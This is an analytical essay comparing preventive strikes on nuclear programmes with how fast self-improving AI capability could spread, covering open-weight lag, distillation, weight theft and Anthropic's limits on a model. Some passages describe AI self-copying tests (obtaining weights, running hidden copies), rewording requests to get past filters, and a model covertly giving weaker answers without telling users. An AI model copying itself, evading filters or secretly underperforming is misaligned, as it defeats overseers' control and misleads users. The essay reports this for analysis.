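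In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, became the first civilian official to analyse in detail what an attack on China's nuclear facilities would achieve. He estimated that it would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not know where all the targets were. He granted that an attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But he had already concluded that China would be a cautious nuclear power, because the United States could destroy it, and he didn't think the threat justified such risks. Bundy complained that a summary of this work "defused the issue too much".

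On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test its bomb rather than attack without provocation. They approached the Soviets once more, and the Soviet ambassador replied that a Chinese bomb had no importance for either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October, less than three weeks before the American presidential election. Burr and Richelson can't tell how much the election influenced Johnson's decision.

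American intelligence had misjudged both how China would make its first bomb and when it would test it. Analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, although it had produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. As late as August, they wrongly predicted that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

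China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. One peaceful outcome can't show that the risk was small, but Johnson had predicted China's caution before the test. The fear of further spread was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998.

The episode complicates Herd's expectation that good advice will move leaders to act. Kennedy was alarmed before anybody had studied the question, and the study made the threat look less serious and the remedy less attractive. Some of the alternatives would also have spread nuclear weapons technology further. In 1961 a senior State Department official proposed encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, and perhaps helping it do so. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, calling this "a jungle path from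 which I see no exit".

### How often states attack nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. An attack counts if a state authorised force against facilities related to a weapons programme in order to delay development of the bomb. The data include wartime raids and surprise attacks in peacetime.

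Attacks on nuclear facilities are uncommon. A later count, which runs to 2007, contains 16, most of them in wars already under way. The first was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactors. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) applies a stricter standard and counts only two attacks in peacetime, both by Israel. That number depends on what counts as peacetime. The United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993, when the Gulf War was over but Iraq was still obstructing inspectors.

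States have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. The table lists the main peacetime cases, most of them from Fuhrmann's survey in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, with Iran added.

| Years | State considering attack | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | No attack; China tested a bomb |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | No attack on the nuclear plant |
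| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, which already had the bomb | No attack |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | No attack; Washington declined to help |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Israel destroyed a reactor |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | No attack; India called off a raid at the last minute |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | No attack; the two sides made a deal |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Israel wrecked a reactor |
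| 2025–26 | Israel and United States | Iran | Repeated bombing |

Israel took part in all three attacks. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* attributes them to a long-standing Israeli principle of denying nuclear weapons to enemies whatever the difficulties. The record of peacetime attack therefore comes largely from one state that had decided on its policy in advance.

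Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had already fought the other country, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. This rules out a computing error, but not mistakes in finding or classifying the cases.

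The 2010 paper found no sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred states from attacking. Fuhrmann's case histories seem to contradict this. The United States refrained from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and India refrained from attacking Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. Both findings could be true if a sense of threat determines which states consider attacking at all, and the likely consequences then determine whether those few states attack.

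In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Their forecast held until June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Israel and Iran had fired directly on each other's territory the year before. This sequence fits their theory, but it also shows that the absence of open war can end quickly.

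If the first developers of AI behave the same way, they will try to stop their enemies and tolerate their friends. The United States stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain in 1946 but never considered bombing British reactors. Herd requires a first developer that stops everyone, and no nuclear power has tried to do that by force. Nuclear powers have also been unwilling to attack one another's programmes, which MAIM would require. Fuhrmann records only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had the bomb. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, and they missed.

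### What the attacks achieved

Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981 set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, according to *Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on Iraqi sources. The raid had long been the standard example of a successful preventive attack, though the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but according to Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work ten years later.

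Syria is a stronger example in favor of preventive attack. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at al Kibar in September 2007, few governments objected, and Syria bulldozed the remains. The reactor was Syria's one essential facility, as Osiraq had been Iraq's, so a single raid could stop the work.

Iran had more facilities, and sabotage offered a way to damage them without starting a war. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. The worm also spread unintentionally to computers around the world, and security researchers analyzed it and published how it worked.

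Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the American attack included 14 "bunker busters", bombs that penetrate deep into the ground. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the programme. According to press reports, a classified American assessment found that it had delayed the programme by perhaps a few months. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, and American and Israeli forces struck nuclear sites again.

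In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said he had seen no sign since June 2025 that Iran was repairing the damaged sites (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). The early estimate assumed that Iran would try to build a bomb, so his statement doesn't show that the estimate was too low.

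The IAEA also says that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. With a little more enrichment, to the 90 per cent that weapons need, that would be enough for up to ten bombs. Experts believe that the stock survived, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without large vehicles if they could reach them.

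Bombing Iran's nuclear sites gained the attackers time but left them knowing much less about what remained. Inspectors can't check what is left, because Iran hasn't let them return to the bombed sites. The attack also stopped the IAEA from inspecting another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. The inspection was planned for 13 June, the day the attack began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

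Of the 16 attacks on nuclear programs up to 2007, those in peacetime caused modest delays, and those in wartime caused less delay because many missed their targets. Attacks worked best when the target country was still far from having a bomb. But the attacker also has the weakest legal case at that stage, and other countries are most likely to condemn the attack. The same would probably be true of an attack on an AI project that was still years from self-improvement.

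### What kept the number at nine

Preventive attacks explain little of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. At most, they have stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran from acquiring them. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed the capacity to build a bomb, but only ten did so, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave states without nuclear weapons a reason not to build them. Members without these weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

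American promises of defence also allowed countries such as Japan, West Germany and South Korea to do without a bomb. Robert Johnson had recommended this kind of reassurance for China's neighbours in 1963, partly to discourage them from building their own weapons. The United States also pressed allies that were tempted to build a bomb, including South Korea and Taiwan, not to do so.

Nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. These controls worked because bomb material is hard to make. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya never built a working enrichment plant, even with the designs and parts it bought.

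A state that gives up nuclear weapons can keep nuclear power, and most states lose little in the exchange. The same offer would be harder to make for AI, because a system that can run a company's research can also do military research. A state that gave up self-improving AI might therefore give up much of its future economic growth.

### How far the comparison holds

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how easily they can be copied. Soviet spies had the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test a copy. A thief who steals model weights already has the finished product. Easy copying also makes bombing less useful. If Iran's uranium could survive in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, a set of weights could survive on a few hard drives. The attacker would have to destroy the chips that run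 them and keep the owner from getting more.

Large data centres are at least as visible as enrichment plants, but their purpose is harder to guess from outside, and American analysts misunderstood what the plants at Baotou and Lanzhou were doing even with photographs of both. In the essays collected by Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons depend on a few distinctive facilities, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. This might help with ordinary weapons, but it would do little about a civilian research system capable of RSI, which is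 dangerous before anybody puts it to military use.

The US government owned the first atomic bombs and could keep the technology secret without losing sales. AI companies make money by selling access to their models, so they are less likely to withhold their technology than the US government was in 1945, and each customer is a possible route for distillation. But governments have also spread dangerous technology for money and influence. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until 1959 and promised it a sample bomb, and France supplied Iraq's Osiraq reactor.

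Four years is also much longer than the leads AI companies have had over one another, which have been a matter of months. A first developer with so little time might have to decide whether to stop others before its advisers could do the kind of study that took Robert Johnson until 1964. But the American lead was worth less than its length suggests, because the United States made so few bombs in its first three years. A few months' lead in self-improving AI might be worth far more, as Cotra argued.

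A single attack might not have been enough, since even a successful war would have left the United States to police a continent. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. Self-improving AI might let a state disarm its rivals with less destruction and then keep watch over them. James Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AI, argues in the Perry World House collection that the attacker could never test such a complicated operation in advance. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack because it wrongly feared that a rival would soon be able to disarm it.

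If the ability did exist, American restraint in the 1940s would be a poor guide to how its owner would use it. The 2007 decision about the reactor at al Kibar is a closer parallel, on a small scale. Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause severe blowback. He refused, and Israel carried out the bombing.

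## Measurements of how fast AI capability spreads

AI developers who release their models' weights have recently taken less than a year to match the best models on sale, but no one has yet had to catch up with a system that improves itself. How long the first developer of such a system would be the only one to have it depends on whether others could keep up once AI does most of the leader's research, rather than a good deal of it as it does now.

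### How close AI is to improving itself

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines and ignores their quality.

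Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, applied standard economic models to the eightfold figure. They imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new lines of code are as good as the old ones. Some of his colleagues disagree. Faster coding has also made review a bottleneck. Anthropic found that people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it, an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall gain.

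Recursive self-improvement also requires judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, as better in 64 per cent of cases. For Anthropic's best model the previous November, the figure was 51 per cent.

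The model had an advantage here because its suggestions were compared with known mistakes. In another 127 moments, when the human's next step was already a good one, the judge preferred the model's suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If, for illustration, one research decision in ten were a wrong turn and the rest were good, the model's suggestion would be better about 24 per cent of the time. That would make the model a useful second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher. Neither set of moments tests whether a model can choose a problem worth working on.

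Claude does much better when somebody else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The multiples depend on how slow the original code was, so the exact figures mean little, but the comparison with a person is fair.

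In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Outsiders have closely examined the overall speedup once, when METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

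METR's estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score for Anthropic's models has been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. The lower figure may be because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

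METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected much less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away.

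Such an extrapolation assumes that AI will learn to do the parts of research that people still do. But an organisation can double its pace of progress while people still make every important choice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

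Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. It evidently believes that knowing how it automates research would help its rivals, and that it can keep at least some of this knowledge to itself.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Hardly any of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

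By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes this as a sign that AI development may speed up. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

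The 46 per cent figure is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that AI does 46 per cent of the research. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage. As agents improve, people also give them harder tasks, which can hold the success rate down.

Surveys have a different weakness, which is that they rely on respondents' own estimates. The median estimate among 130 research employees at Anthropic was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had some doubts about even those numbers.

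Standard tests of AI research don't settle whether an agent can improve the highly refined methods that leading companies use. METR (2026) pointed out in July that many of them use textbook problems, which an agent might solve without having that ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve. On present evidence, AI does most of the coding and a growing share of the experiments at the leading companies, while people still decide what to work on.

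### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can test them. The usual method is to find when a closed model first reached a new open-weight model's score. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

Epoch AI, the research group that maintains this index, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind between January and May 2026. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of six to seven months in computer security alone in October 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* did the same calculation with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and found a lag of 3.4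 months in June 2026, down from a peak of nearly 10 months in December 2024.

The results depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident, but they can't do either with private questions they have never seen.

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
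|---|---|
| Epoch's index, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how these models would do at unfamiliar work, and research is mostly unfamiliar work. If so, the headline figure of three or four months is too low for predicting who could copy RSI.

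The company with the best open-weight model keeps changing. In the figures collected by *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek's V3 led in December 2024, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led in June 2026. Moonshot and MiniMax have also been releasing models close behind the frontier. A first developer that wanted to stop the next open-weight rival couldn't be sure which company to watch.

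### What a gap in months leaves out

The first developer's closest rivals would probably be other companies that keep their weights private. These are the scores of some leading models from early 2026 on Epoch's index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 158.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 156.2 |
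| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 |

Only about three points separated the four American companies, and each score is uncertain by more than that. Even Kimi's uncertainty range overlaps with GPT-5.5's. A first developer might therefore have several competitors much closer behind it than the lag of open-weight models suggests.

Public scores can also make a lead look smaller than it is. They measure the lead from a closed model's release, when its developer may already have been using it for months. Mowshowitz points out that the recent acceleration at Anthropic shows up clearly only when the data include its unreleased models. The makers of open-weight models also test them before release, so the two delays partly cancel out. The delays might not cancel out for RSI, because a company that feared its spread could use its best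 system for research and never release it.

As Cotra warned, each month of lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If a follower stays four months behind, the gap is whatever the leader has gained in the past four months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The next table shows the gap that a four-month lag would produce at that pace and at two faster ones.

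| Pace of the leader | Gap with a four-month lag |
|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 5 points |
| Twice as fast | 9 points |
| Ten times as fast | 47 points |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 32 points higher on the index than the March 2023 version of GPT-4. If AI research sped up tenfold, a four-month lag might therefore mean a larger difference in ability than three years of progress has produced. The index may not be meaningful at scores that high.

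The gap in ability may already be widening. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the leaders by an average of four months and eight points, though four months of progress at the usual pace adds only about five points. The leaders may have been speeding up, or they may have happened to release better models just as open-weight developers caught up with the old ones.

Other factors make a gap in ability matter less. A follower can give a weaker model more time and more attempts at each problem. It can also learn from the leader's success which approaches work, and spend less time on ones that don't. The leader and follower may also both have reached the level of ability that research requires, beyond which chips and data matter more than the model's score.

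The technology newsletter Interconnects argues, by contrast, that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. If automated research is one of these tasks, even a narrow gap would matter, because for some months only the leading developers' models could do it at all.

### Copying through the model's answers

Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic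 to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month, in a memo to a committee of the US Congress. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy how its Gemini models reason.

These figures count questions and answers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much ability the exchanges transferred. If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would come to 80 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many, so the answers could have replaced only a tiny part of the basic training.

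But a small amount of good data can have a large effect late in training. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its R1 model, to train much smaller models, which became far better at reasoning. By that standard, the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax were more than enough to matter, if the companies used them for training and the answers were good. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look less important. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary testing, which AI companies do on their rivals' products.

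Distillation works best for skills that show up in a model's answers, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug. Those answers mostly don't reveal what the developer knows about training the next model. An AI that did research for paying customers would reveal more of this knowledge, since its answers would include its choice of experiments. A company could prevent this by using the system only internally, but it would lose those sales.

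The measured lag already reflects whatever followers have gained from distillation. If leaders cut off access to their models, the lag would probably lengthen, but no one has measured by how much. Followers would still have their own researchers, published papers and models they had copied earlier.

### Stolen weights

In 2024, RAND published a scale of five security levels for how well a developer protects its model weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker than the one below it.

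| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that no company could reach security level 5 at the time, and that getting there would take years and probably government help. Self-improving AI would be among the highest priorities an intelligence agency could have. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it didn't claim to withstand the most sophisticated state attackers.

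The best-known losses of model weights were leaks by people who already had access to them. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model stayed near the frontier for long, and both companies have since released better weights.

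In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. They would help someone build AI, but they don't contain a model.

These cases are weak evidence of how well companies could protect RSI. They involve insiders and trusted partners, whereas attackers at levels 4 and 5 are rarely caught publicly. A thief would want to hide a successful theft, and the victim might not notice it or might have reasons not to disclose it.

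Theft is the only route that could eliminate the lag overnight, but what the thief could do with the system would depend on how many chips they had.

### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. RepliBench divides the task of an AI copying itself into obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest version of each group, it met that threshold in nine.

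The models did well at renting computers and writing programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running. In December 2025 the institute reported that success on its self-copying tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It still thought models were unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world. Those models are well behind today's best, so the figures are probably too low for 2026.

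In a 2024 study from Fudan University in China, two open-weight models copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The researchers had already given each model access to its own weights and a computer that could run them. Anyone can copy an open-weight model by hand, so the models' ability to copy themselves under these conditions adds little to the risk of them spreading.

The tests measure whether a model can copy itself, but Herd's scenario depends more on who controls the copies. If an obedient AI makes a thousand copies of itself for its owner, there is still one holder, who is now much harder to disarm. The number of holders rises only if somebody else takes over a copy. Large models also need far more hardware than an ordinary computer has, so hidden copies would have to run on expensive machines without anyone noticing the cost.

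### The falling cost of running AI

Once somebody has a system, the price of using it limits how much they can do with it. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

Price declines vary widely around this average. Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In the group's September figures, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75 per cent accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold.

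In Epoch's October 2026 work on computer security, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If the cost fell at the average rate, each attack would cost less than a restaurant meal within two years, and people who can't afford one now would be able to.

All of these figures are for running an existing model. The cost of training a new one seems to fall more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, so if chip prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. More states and large companies could then afford to train a system, but Herd's teenagers would have to wait for someone to release or leak it.

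Followers have sometimes done better than that rate suggests. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, a figure it calls speculative, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower. Moonshot may also have saved some computation by distilling OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, in which case those companies did part of the computation behind Kimi K2.5.

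Meanwhile, the leading developers use the savings from falling prices to run more AI. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a tenth were using more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. At the average rate of price decline, a rival could buy that day's work a year later for about $1,800, but the leader would have made another year of progress by then.

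### Whether self-improvement would widen the lead

The Rundown AI observes that a company that builds the best model can use it before anyone else. The company can put that model to work on the next one, which is the main reason to expect its lead to grow. If a follower starts four months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower doesn't, the follower will be eight months behind after a year.

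The data don't clearly show this happening. METR dates the doubling at Anthropic from October 2025, and in the following months the lag on Epoch's index grew only from about three months to four. If the leaders doubled their pace, the followers must have sped up nearly as much, whether by using AI in their own research or by copying. But Epoch's latest general comparison is from May, and the private benchmarks and security tests show longer lags. Part of the acceleration also took place in models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

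Today a company that is behind can make up for having fewer chips with clever researchers. Computing power may matter more once AI does the research, because the number of chips will then also determine how many researchers a company has. China looks weak in this respect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it gives a rough sense of the difference in scale between China and the United States.

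A thief who steals a self-improving system starts level with the leader, but if he has only 7 per cent of the leader's computing power, he soon falls behind unless he steals again. If the pace of research is proportional to computing power, he makes less than a month's progress while the leader makes a year's. If the pace rises only with the square root of computing power, because many experiments duplicate one another, he makes about three months' progress in that year.

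Followers would catch up if self-improvement ran into diminishing returns. The leader would slow down as gains became harder to find, while followers were still making or copying the easier gains. METR saw no sign that this would happen within a year, but it could only examine research that people still direct.

Herd's scenario begins once a follower's AI can improve itself without people, even if the follower is still behind the leader. If the lag stays between four and ten months, and nobody prevents it, a second developer will have such an AI within a year of the first. The first might by then be so far ahead that it could easily stop the second. If research ran at ten times its old pace, a six-month lag would give the first developer the equivalent of five years' progress, compared with one year's progress if research ran at twice its old pace.

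## What leading developers and governments have done so far

In June 2026 Anthropic put its most capable model on general sale but limited how much the model would help anyone else build frontier AI, partly because, it said, recent models can speed up their own development. The model was well short of RSI, but this restriction is the closest any company has publicly come to the decision Herd's first developer would face. Over the next few months the US government ordered the model withdrawn from foreigners, OpenAI twice stopped part of its own work, and the United States and China agreed to talk about AI incidents.

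### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model off the market because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released a successor in two versions that share the same weights. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen each request). If a request concerned hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

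Anthropic handled requests about frontier AI development differently. Fable 5 would answer them itself, but less well than it could, and the user wouldn't know. The launch announcement left this out. It was disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. The limits covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or making small changes to its weights. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

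Hiding the limits probably made them harder to get around. Someone probing the filter can see from an open refusal that an attempt has failed, and can keep rewording the request until it works. They learn much less from a slightly worse answer. Sceptics replied that a well-funded Chinese laboratory would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, which would fool ordinary researchers instead.

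*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that complaints began within hours. They came from open-source developers who already thought Anthropic was too closed, and from safety experts who usually side with it. Much AI safety research involves training models, so these experts couldn't tell whether a poor answer reflected the model's full ability or a deliberate limit on it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned".

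By Herd's definition, the model was aligned with Anthropic rather than with Lambert. A customer who rents a model doesn't control it as an owner of the weights does, and the developer can later decide what the customer may use it for. Selling access therefore adds fewer holders, in Herd's sense, than users.

Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic ended the secrecy. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking did. Anthropic warned that the visible filter might stop more harmless requests while the company refined the classifiers. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction, but the company kept it.

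The restriction still applies to Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. All three pass a "narrow set" of tasks to Opus 5, which has replaced Opus 4.8 in this role. These tasks include systems for training across many machines, the design of AI chips, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Outsiders therefore get better help than they did in June, but still not Anthropic's best. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests in this category, even if the user gets no answer, to discourage organised attempts to break the filter.

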